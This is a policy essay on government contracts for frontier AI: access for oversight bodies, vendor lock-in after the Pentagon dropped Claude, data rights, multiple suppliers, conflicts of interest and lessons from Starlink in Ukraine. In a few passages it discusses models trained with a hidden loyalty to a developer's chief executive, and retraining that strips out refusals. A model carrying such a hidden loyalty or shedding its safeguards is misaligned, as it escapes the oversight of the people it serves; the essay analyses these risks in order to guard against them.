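The simplest term is a ban on exclusive supply. The developer would promise not to give any public body sole use of a model, and no customer could veto another public body's purchase. A shortage of computing power can have the same effect as a veto, so the contract should also reserve some capacity for oversight bodies, which have only a few hundred staff and would need little. The ban should be based on what models can do rather than what they are called, because an army may need a version adapted to classified data that would be useless to a court.

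A time limit needs a starting point and a consequence. CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, so a head start that lasts until release may never end. The limit could instead be 30 days from when the first official gets access, after which either the agency would lose access or its overseers would gain it. Until the overseers had access, the agency could not use the model to prepare requests for new powers, and the overseers would face no deadlines. Suspending the deadlines has very little downside, and in the example it would have moved the hearing to April.

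The developer's own early access also needs a limit, or its chief executive will have the longest head start. A contract could require the company to tell CAISI when its staff begin using a covered model internally, and to give testers access then. The August framework reportedly asks for versions close to launch, which is late for limiting that head start.

Separating testers from operational users would mean naming the testers, keeping the model on isolated machines and forbidding anyone to use the results in operations. This is difficult for cyber testing, because the people best able to judge an attack tool often work for agencies that carry out attacks. The ban would also need an exception for flaws in real software, which testers should report for repair. The June order sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse that could receive these reports. A duty to report every flaw would remove the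 temptation to keep a few for espionage, but intelligence agencies would certainly resist it.

Legislatures, courts and auditors need their own access to models as capable as the executive's. Forethought wants lawmakers and judges to have training, custom tools and technical experts, and wants the Government Accountability Office to have more capacity to audit AI in national security. A contract can provide the model itself by requiring a developer that sells to the executive to offer these bodies an equally capable version on the same day and at the same price. Each body should sign its own agreement, since a president could cancel one that the executive holds. The executive should also not be able to read what these bodies ask the model. Access alone would not be enough. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that even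 technology leaders inside the executive said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use Mythos.

Giving all developers equal terms would also limit government favouritism among them. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview of the August framework. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the government could use its say over early access against companies in conflict with it. Published criteria, one timetable for every developer and written reasons for rejecting a partner would make such favouritism harder to hide.

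These terms don't suit open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan reports that the framework seems to leave them out, which could spare their developers an obstacle or push customers towards "government-approved" rivals. Publishing the weights gives the overseer and the agency the same model on the same day, but attackers get it too.

### Dangerous capabilities and the case for narrow access

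The security case for a short period of narrow access is strong. Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If the people who maintain that software get the model first, they can fix the vulnerabilities before attackers start looking for them. Each additional user also increases the risk of a leak. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) describes how members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Since the list of users was already short, that leak supports stricter security at least as much as a shorter list.

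A short access list also excludes most cyber defenders. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects that government control of access keeps the best tools from defenders and global partners who need them, and says the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws someone had used Fable to find. If so, suspending Fable protected very little. Both companies earn money from wide release, so neither is impartial.

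The danger comes mostly from particular capabilities, and a committee checking a surveillance budget doesn't need a model that writes attack code. The developer could give the committee the same model with its refusals on cyberattacks intact, while testers and chosen defenders use a less restricted version until they have repaired the worst flaws. OpenAI already describes varying access by user and by risk. Auditors would need the less restricted version only to check what an agency had done with it, and a few auditors with security clearances could do that on the agency's premises.

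## More than one supplier, and the right to switch

A government with early access to the strongest model can still be in a weak position with its developer. If switching suppliers would take months, the developer can raise its price, narrow the permitted uses or delay an update, and the government will usually accept this as long as switching would be worse. Even without a threat, officials who know they can't replace a model before the next operation will avoid a quarrel with its developer.

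Contracts can reduce this vendor lock-in by keeping several suppliers available and making it easier to leave any of them. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long switching can take without such terms.

### Seven months to replace Claude

According to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with four developers in July 2025, but in early 2026 Claude was the only one of their models running on its classified networks. The Pentagon therefore had only one supplier for its most sensitive work.

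MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving them up to six months to phase it out. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Moving the work took far longer. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

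Much of the difficulty came from what people had built around the model. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system used prompts and workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Staff also expected to lose agents they had created to search large datasets, and some went back to querying data by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

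By the original deadline in late August, a government lawyer was giving 30 September as the completion date, Outlook Business reported. Emil Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 5 October, a little over seven months after the exit began, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, and the public record doesn't settle which is right.

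That figure could mislead in both directions. Some staff deliberately moved slowly because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end, so a more willing department might have finished sooner. But Anthropic kept supplying the model throughout and had offered to help with the transition. If a developer withdrew suddenly, the government would have to do without the model while it switched.

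Michael called the department's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind its rivals.

### Terms that make leaving cheaper

A standard interface lets the customer's software send the same kind of request to any approved model. This is fairly easy to arrange, but it solves only part of the problem, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. The customer also needs to own its prompts, workflows, agent designs and test questions in a form that another supplier can use. The test questions may be the most valuable, because officials can use them to check within days whether a new model can replace the old one.

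Exit assistance terms require the departing supplier to keep the service running for a set period and help move the work. Judging only from the case of Claude, six months would be a reasonable minimum for a model embedded in military systems, and three months might be enough for an office assistant.

Escrow protects the customer if a supplier disappears. An independent third party holds a copy of the product and releases it to the customer if a listed event occurs, such as bankruptcy. For a frontier model, the copy would have to include the weights, which are a target for theft and are of little use without the computers and staff to run them. If the listed events include "refusal to provide the service", a government could obtain the weights as soon as the developer enforced a use restriction. The list should therefore exclude suspensions that the contract permits, and someone outside the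 executive branch should decide whether an event has occurred.

The US budget office requires some of these protections in civilian purchases. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the office's memorandum M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. Agencies should ask bidders for clear practices on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and keeping prices transparent. The contract must include terms against lock-in, which can give the agency rights to code and models the supplier produces under it. An agency that decides not to extend a contract should work with the supplier on a plan for transferring data and anything derived from it.

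The memorandum also suggests that agencies favour bidders whose pricing does not include minimum spending, tied products or exclusive discounts. These terms can lock an agency in even when the technology is easy to replace, because an agency that has prepaid for three years of one model has little reason to try another.

M-25-22 does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI acquired as a component of a national security system. Relying on one developer would be most dangerous in these cases, where protection depends on what each agency negotiates. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Protecting AI and Cloud in Defense Competition Act* (2025), would have filled part of this gap by requiring a competition for each purchase of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) and exclusive government rights to use government data.

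### Rights in software and technical data

A customer can switch suppliers only if it may legally use, change and share what it has paid for. US defence contracts handle this through "data rights", which the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Strategy* uses as shorthand for the department's licence rights in technical data and computer software. The company normally keeps ownership, and what the government may do with the data or software depends mainly on who paid for its development.

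| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and share the material for any purpose |
| Government purpose rights | The government and the company both paid | Use it and share it with other contractors for government work, usually for five years before the rights become unlimited |
| Limited rights | Technical data about something a company developed at its own expense | Use it internally, with few exceptions for sharing |
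| Restricted rights | Non-commercial software a company developed at its own expense | Run it on a limited number of computers, with little sharing |
| Commercial licence | Software on sale to the public | Whatever the seller's usual licence allows |
| Specially negotiated licence | The parties want something different | Whatever they agree |

Developers built their frontier models mostly with private money and sell them commercially, so a government normally gets a commercial licence, with no right to the weights. It may get more rights if it pays for an adapted version. In an "other transaction" agreement, the parties have to write the terms covering these rights themselves.

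Broad rights can be poor value. A government purpose licence lets every agency share the material with its own contractors, which is far more than one programme needs. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) warns that the price may be prohibitive and describes a move towards specially negotiated licences. For an AI service, such a licence could cover the prompts, test results and adapted components that a replacement supplier would need, but not the general model.

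GSA's drafts asked for too much by proposing that the government own all outputs and runtime logs. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) called this "commercially unworkable". The government needs its outputs, but a log may reveal how the developer's system works, and a replacement supplier might not need most of the log.

A government also can't use its right to data if the supplier never delivers the data. The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions* notes that the standard clauses do not require delivery, so each contract must list what the supplier has to hand over. When the need is uncertain, it suggests a priced option, which fixes the price at the start and lets the government decide later whether to buy. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* also recommends tying each deliverable and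 its licence to a specific line in the contract.

### The F-35 and the August 2025 guidance

The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when a government doesn't secure the means to switch suppliers early enough. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the aircraft in 2001 and expected the company to manage much of its support, so it did not secure all the technical data it would need to maintain the aircraft itself or hire another company to do so. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called this a serious mistake that had created a perpetual monopoly. Congress's auditors found that year that only about 55% of F-35s were fit to fly a mission at any given time, well below the target, and that missing technical data was among the obstacles to repairing them.

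Buying the data afterwards is expensive because the supplier knows that the customer cannot leave. GAO found that gaps in data rights had left several weapon programmes dependent on a single supplier, with higher costs, longer repairs and few remedies once the weapons were in service. The law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights in the data needed to operate and maintain what it buys, but not in detailed manufacturing or process data. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to manufacturing data would be the training method, which a developer would guard at least as closely.

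Planning is still uneven. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed four Air Force programmes, and three could not produce specific evidence of how they had decided what data they needed.

In August 2025 the Pentagon tried to avoid repeating the problem with AI by issuing guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes, a supplement to the Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025). Its aims include maintaining systems without depending on a contractor, letting the government or other companies modify them, and moving them to other platforms or to allies. If a programme will retrain a model or move it, officials should plan how to secure rights to the training data, the weights and the supporting documents. The guidance notes that buying AI as a service complicates this. In that case the government may never receive anything it could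 modify.

Trope counts nine references to retraining in the guidance's fifteen pages and objects that it never specifies who will do the retraining or for what purpose. Retraining can adapt a model to new data, but the guidance also connects the weights with the ability to "modify the model's behavior", which could include removing a refusal that the developer trained into the model. Trope gives the example of a system bought for aerial reconnaissance that the department later retrains to choose targets for a drone.

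The same licence that frees a government from depending on one company can therefore also free it from that company's limits. A contract could allow the first without the second by letting the government, or a rival company it hires, retrain the model for listed purposes, and by requiring every retrained version to pass the same refusal tests as the original. Someone outside the department would have to run those tests, because a developer that has handed over its weights would not see the results.

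### Split awards for engines, cloud computing and rockets

Good exit terms help only if there is another supplier to switch to. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made all the engines for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines had serious reliability problems, and officials thought the company was slow to fix them. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in February 1984 it gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. Pratt & Whitney improved its offer and won just over half of the following year's order.

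The Air Force divided the order again each year, so both companies had a reason to keep improving. Congress's auditors later cited savings of about a fifth of the engines' lifetime cost. The Air Force also had the F-16's engine bay redesigned to take either engine, so the bay served roughly as a standard interface.

Keeping a second supplier costs money at first. The Pentagon cancelled a second engine for the F-35 in 2011 because it decided the engine was not worth the remaining development cost. A second supplier is easier to justify in AI, because developers already pay to build competing models for their commercial customers. The state mostly has to pay for certification, integration and spare capacity.

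The Pentagon first tried to buy cloud computing from a single company. Its JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, went to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the award. The Pentagon's inspector general could not determine whether the White House had intervened, partly because officials declined to answer questions about their communications with it. A court halted work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

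The Defense Department replaced JEDI with JWCC, which it awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders, so a president who dislikes one of them has less to gain from interfering in a single decision. However, JWCC gives the department a choice mainly when it places an order. Software built around one company's services may still be hard to move to another.

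In 2003, Congress made it US policy to keep at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, available for national security satellites. Boeing and Lockheed Martin each had one, but in 2006 they merged their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA). Both rockets then came from one company, and costs rose sharply until SpaceX qualified to compete in 2015. An AI contract meant to secure a second source should count independent developers rather than models, because two models from one company could share a flaw, a policy or a secret loyalty.

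In 2020 the military gave ULA about 60% of a group of launches and SpaceX 40%. In 2025 it divided another 54 launches, giving 28 to SpaceX, 19 to ULA and 7 to Blue Origin. When ULA's new rocket was late, the Space Force moved some satellites to SpaceX.

The same approach worked less well for NASA. It hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, but Boeing's spacecraft was still not ready for regular flights in June 2025. That month, during an argument with Trump, Elon Musk threatened to retire SpaceX's spacecraft, then withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had two contracts but only one American spacecraft it could rely on, much as the Pentagon had four AI agreements but only one model on its classified networks.

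### One supplier or three

Suppose a defence department relies on AI for a fixed amount of work each day, and a supplier withdraws without notice. Replacing the supplier's model takes 210 days, about as long as it took to replace Claude, and the work it did resumes at a steady pace over that period. On average, half of that work goes undone each day until the replacement is complete.

| Arrangement | Work that stops | Time to restore it | Total loss |
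|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | All of it | 210 days | 105 days' work |
| Three suppliers, each with separate systems | One third | 210 days | 35 days' work |
| Three suppliers, with every task already tested on a second model | One third | One day | About four hours' work |

Splitting the work reduces the loss to a third. Preparing each task for a second model removes nearly all of the remaining loss, so a contract that only divides the money misses most of the benefit. The department has to test this preparation regularly by switching off one model and checking that the others can take over.

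If one of three suppliers leaves, the other two also need enough spare capacity to each take on half as much work again. With two suppliers, the remaining one would need to do twice as much, and with four, each remaining supplier would need to do a third more. When computing power is scarce, a developer won't keep that capacity free unless the government pays for it under the contract. The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If all three models run in one company's data centres, or reach soldiers only through Palantir's software, that company can still interrupt all three.

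The table also shows how much a developer can achieve by refusing. If a developer suspends service because a president is using its model against the legislature, the president loses months of AI work if that developer is the only supplier, but only an afternoon if there are three well-prepared suppliers.

### Competition to drop restrictions

In the February 2026 talks, Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, according to a court account that Trope quotes. A week before the ban, Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that if Anthropic held firm, the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". The prediction was not entirely right, because OpenAI's replacement deal included limits, but the February limits were looser than those Anthropic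 had insisted on.

More suppliers can mean weaker limits. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of refusing to support a certain surveillance programme, whatever the others do. With one supplier, the programme has a 20% chance of getting a model. With more, it fails only if they all refuse, so its chance rises to 49% with three suppliers and 67% with five. In reality, developers influence each other. A company that expects a rival to accept may conclude that by refusing it would lose the contract without protecting anyone.

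Even so, Rozenshtein gives a good reason to keep the government free to choose its suppliers. A future president should be able to stop using xAI's models if that company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. The right to switch works the same way whichever company set the limits. The freedom to use several suppliers also protects against a danger that use restrictions barely address. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive can do less harm if it runs a third of the army's systems than if it runs all of them.

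More suppliers can strengthen limits if the government needs the agreement of several at once. For a short list of sensitive tasks, such as locating members of the legislature, the contract could require models from two developers to accept the request. If each model had the same 80% chance of refusing, independently of the other, both would accept only 4% of the time. Legitimate requests would also fail more often, so the list would have to be short, and a judge or other outside official would need a way to approve urgent requests. The arrangement would work only if the government couldn't swap in a more compliant second model whenever it disliked the answer.

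### Common minimum terms and antitrust law

A government cannot shop around for looser terms if every supplier has to include the same minimum restrictions. The minimum could be the clause against seizures of power and a ban on tracking people for their political views. Developers could still offer stricter terms and compete on price and quality.

However, the value of common terms depends on who writes them. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction is also a common term, and it makes contracts with no limits beyond the law the standard. An administration that wanted fewer restrictions would be unlikely to set strong minimum limits on itself.

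Developers could try to agree on minimum contract terms and refuse to sell without them, but in the United States this would be legally dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence. In 1978 the Court had rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

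Developers could point out that their agreement covered uses, not prices, which might persuade a court to weigh its benefits and harms before condemning it, but the litigation would still take years. The Justice Department, which brings federal antitrust cases, is also part of the executive branch that the agreement was meant to restrain.

Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. Each company can publish its own terms and match a rival's, as long as they have no agreement to do so. Companies can also lobby Congress together for a legal minimum, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to government. They could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed standard, although a hostile administration could say that it would.

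A single developer could also negotiate a clause in which the department promises not to carry out the forbidden task with anyone's AI, so switching suppliers would not release it from the promise. A government that objects to a restriction on one product would probably object more strongly to this, and the developer would be unlikely to learn if the department used a rival's model for the task. The clause would at least give officials inside the department a written promise to point to.

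Even if every developer accepted minimum contract terms, a government could still download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it on its own computers, where no supplier could object. The model might be weaker than the best commercial ones, but a government doesn't need the best model to list a few hundred opponents.

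## Limits on the supplier's own influence over the state

A government that can replace its supplier may still let that supplier shape its decisions. A developer can advise officials on what to buy, learn government plans that its competitors don't see, or withdraw a service during a war. US law addresses some of these problems, but mostly through rules designed for consultants and foreign shareholders.

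### Briefings, advice and war games in the 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI paid for prototypes. The awards also aimed to improve the companies' understanding of national security needs, according to the official announcement quoted in Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*.

The exchange of information in all four agreements serves this aim. The Intercept found that the Pentagon's briefings on missions and threats are meant to "inform development / release of technologies". Military plans may therefore influence what a company builds and when it releases it. The companies also agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy" on AI, in the words of Google's agreement. The documents give the example of Google, which will report on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible deployment.

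Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises that simulate a crisis. Suppose one exercise concerns a naval blockade, and officers have an hour to decide whether a model should choose which ships to track. The developer's engineer knows best what the model can do, so the officers will probably follow the engineer's advice and may later treat it as normal practice. The developer also learns where the armed forces plan to depend on its product, and thus how much a refusal or a price rise would hurt them.

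Officials have good reason to want this advice. Under the agreements, one purpose of the developers' risk forecasts is to avoid "strategic surprise." But Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that the forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. Forecasts of an arms race also support the case for buying more AI.

The Intercept separately reported a broader objection from Khlaaf. She worries that private companies influence decisions in war that are the state's responsibility, including through guardrails that constrain military use. Her objection therefore applies to a developer that restricts the armed forces as well as to one that helps them choose targets.

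### Conflicts of interest

Under US procurement rules, a contractor has an "organisational conflict of interest" if its other work or interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* names the three types from case law: unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity.

A contractor has unequal access to information when it learns something on one contract that helps it win another. A developer that heard about the Pentagon's plans for AI in logistics could start building the right product months before the Pentagon invited bids. Since all four developers can receive such briefings, companies outside that group would be the most disadvantaged. The agency can give every bidder the same information, or require the developer to separate the staff who attend briefings from those who prepare bids. Separation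 is difficult when the same few researchers decide what a company's next model will do.

Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it later competes for. A developer advising on strategy might recommend a safety test on which its own model happens to do well. The traditional remedy is to bar the adviser from the later contract, but all four developers advise the Pentagon, so this would exclude most of the strongest models. Officials would do better to take written advice from several developers, show it to every bidder, and draft the requirements themselves.

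A contractor's objectivity is impaired when it has to judge something that affects its own business, as when a developer forecasts the risks of its own models. The same problem arises, less obviously, when an agency uses a model to score bids that include one from the model's developer. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, it may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Separating staff does not help, because the whole company has an interest in the result, so someone outside the company has to make the assessment.

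These rules have two large gaps. An agency head can waive them if applying them would not serve the government's interest. They are also part of the FAR, which does not cover other transaction agreements such as those of July 2025, so the parties to those agreements have to write any protection into the text.

The government also began modernising the rules but has not finished. In 2022 Congress told the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, to update them. The council published its proposal in the Federal Register as *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025). According to *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse* (Prince, Ramish and colleagues, 2025), the proposal would have added updated definitions, worked examples and standard contract clauses. It would also have moved the rules from Part 9 of the FAR to Part 3.

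The Trump administration then began a wider overhaul of the FAR, and Fox Rothschild reports that the new Part 3 left the proposal out. The formal rules the council proposed on 23 June 2026 cover Part 3 but not Part 9, according to the list in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* (2026) describes Part 3 as covering improper business practices and personal conflicts, which concern individual employees. Organisational conflicts therefore seem to remain in Part 9, without the 2025 definitions or clauses. An agency buying frontier AI should write its own conflict terms, which it can still do.

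### Could the rules for foreign owners apply to a founder?

When a foreign investor might influence a company that does classified work, US security officials can choose from measures of varying strictness instead of rejecting the company.

| Instrument | When officials use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor has too few votes to elect a director | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified information |
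| Security control agreement | The investor can have a board seat but does not control the company | At least one government-approved outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance, joins the board |
| Special security agreement | The investor controls the company | Outside directors outnumber the investor's, and the most secret work may need extra approval |
| Proxy agreement | The investor controls the company | Cleared US citizens cast the investor's votes and oversee the business independently |
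| Voting trust | The investor controls the company | Cleared US trustees also take legal title to the shares |

Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the investor still receives the profits and can keep a say in a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company. A company can do a great deal of secret work despite limits on its owner's control, as the American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems does under a special security agreement.

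An American's control of a company does not by itself trigger any of these instruments. But a military that depends on the company may be just as exposed to a domestic founder's decisions as to a foreign investor's. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) lists SpaceX, which now includes xAI, among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Elon Musk therefore heads one company that supplies the Pentagon with rockets, satellite communications and a frontier model.

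A contract could adapt the lighter instruments fairly easily. For example, the developer's board could pass a resolution barring its chief executive from suspending a government service, altering a government model or seeing military briefings without the approval of a committee of outside directors. US security rules already let a board exclude an executive from classified information.

A stronger version would resemble a proxy agreement. The developer would put its government business into a subsidiary with its own cleared engineers, computers and copy of the model. Independent proxy holders would decide whether to suspend service, and the founder would keep the profits. But the parent company would still train each new model, so it could train a secret loyalty into the model or withhold an update. The subsidiary would therefore need a right to receive new versions on time, and outside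 inspectors would need access to the parent's training process.

Choosing the proxy holders is a more serious problem. When a company's owner is foreign, the government approves them. If it did the same for a domestic developer, an administration could help pick the people who decide whether to refuse its requests. The developer's independent directors could nominate them instead, and the executive branch could object only in writing and on security grounds. A proxy arrangement would be excessive for most purchases, but reasonable for a system whose sudden loss would halt military operations.

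### Golden shares and government stakes

A golden share gives its holder special veto rights, however small the stake. The US government received one in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel. The government can block some plant closures and any move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. The terms give these powers to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he chooses, while he is president. When he leaves office, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

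In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that the government would use its veto. If so, the government can influence a company by threatening a veto without formally using it, which leaves little for a court to review.

An ordinary equity stake can have a similar effect. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already awarded. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. But two weeks earlier President Trump had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation, so Intel's managers had reason to heed his wishes regardless of the share agreement's terms. In June 2026 Fortune reported that both Trump and progressive Democrats were suggesting public ownership in AI.

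For a developer, the most dangerous golden share would include a veto over ending or restricting service to the government. A president could then use the government's rights as a shareholder to override the developer's use restrictions, without going to court or asking Congress. A financial stake would also give the government a conflict of interest, because it would profit from giving that developer a contract or regulating its rivals harshly.

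A better-designed share could restrain the chief executive without giving the president the same power. Its veto could cover a few decisions, such as selling the company abroad or removing a model's rules against helping with a coup. A board chosen by both parties in the legislature could hold the share, which would expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it. If the aim is to give the public part of the profits from AI, non-voting shares would be enough.

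### What happened to Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became essential to Ukraine's army after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Elon Musk switched it on within ten hours of a Ukrainian minister's request. That September, Ukraine asked him to provide coverage for an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol in Crimea. He refused because he feared nuclear retaliation. Copp (2023) notes in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that Musk had no military contract at the time and was providing terminals for free.

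Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage of Crimea switched off. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed.

There is stronger evidence of a shutdown in the Kherson region at around the same time. In a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), three people said that Musk told an engineer to cut coverage there and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official said troops failed to encircle a Russian position as a result, although Ukraine later retook the area. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate but did not identify an error. Soldiers and a drone expert also described outages, so the shutdown probably happened, but its length and Musk's motive are less certain.

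Ukraine also lost service on about 1,300 Starlink terminals at the end of 2022 because the government could not pay the monthly fee of $2,500 each, or roughly $3.3 million in total, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Pentagon will buy Starlink terminals for Ukraine* (2023). SpaceX objected to some military uses of Starlink as well, which its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said were "not part of any agreement", according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms SpaceX deal for Ukraine Starlink services* (2023).

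In June 2023 the Pentagon approved a contract for 400 to 500 new Starlink terminals and, according to Ukrainska Pravda, gained control of their signal settings in Ukraine. According to Isaacson, in Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon*, Musk gave up control over where the terminals worked and on what terms. Ukraine was using more than 42,000 terminals, so the contract covered about one per cent of them. By December 2024 two contracts gave 3,000 terminals access to Starshield, the encrypted military version of Starlink, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

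The contracts were meant to take the decision away from Musk, but they did not give it to Ukraine. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, just after Trump and Musk had both criticised Ukraine for attacking Russian oil refineries. Goldenziel writes in *Ουκρανία* that Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly learned of the limit from SpaceX's customer service.

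Accounts differ on who ordered the limit. Musk did, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times (*Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*) and CBS News (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). The Journal's sources disagree about whether he spoke to Trump first. Three officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. Trump denied giving the order, and Hegseth said Starlink could make decisions about its own terms of service.

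*Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reports that SpaceX had unlocked the terminals by 24 October. President Zelensky reported new restrictions on 12 November (Jewett, 2026, *Ukraine Reports More Restrictions to Starshield Access*), but SpaceX called the claim false. In a letter published in The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Musk that SpaceX had no authority to change the service unilaterally and had given no substantive response to repeated requests for a briefing. The terms of Ukraine's access are largely classified, according to UA.News' *Himes may not support SpaceX funding over Starshield disruptions* (2026), so the public cannot check who had the right to impose the limit.

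The contracts also could not separate Starshield from the company's own network. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* explains that Starshield has a few hundred satellites and relies on about 11,000 commercial Starlink satellites to relay data. A government model running in a developer's data centre has a similar weakness, even if the contract gives the customer control.

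Presidents have also found Musk's control of Starlink useful. Enikos' *Starlink* cites a Reuters report that both the Biden and Trump administrations asked him to switch the service on or off in other countries. An informal request to a chief executive can spare a government from defending the decision publicly.

### Terms that keep a service running

After the Crimea refusal, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime. Such an assurance would not have been enough in October 2026, when Starshield was still running but was useless to fast drones. Each problem in Ukraine suggests a more precise term for an AI contract.

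| Problem in Ukraine | Possible term in an AI contract |
|---|---|
| Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea | List in advance the places, users and operations the developer must support |
| Terminals stopped when payments lapsed | Keep the service running for 90 days while the parties settle a payment dispute |
| Starshield failed above a certain speed | Guarantee a minimum capacity, response time and model version |
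| Ukraine received no warning | Notify every government that relies on the service, including allies outside the contract |
| Musk and US officials each denied responsibility | Require a signed order from a named person for any restriction, with a copy to the legislature |

The contract should also define what counts as valid notice of withdrawal. When Musk threatened in 2025 to retire SpaceX's spacecraft, NASA's lawyers had to consider whether the threat counted as notice that the company was ending the contract. A developer's notice should come from its board and take effect only after a fixed period.

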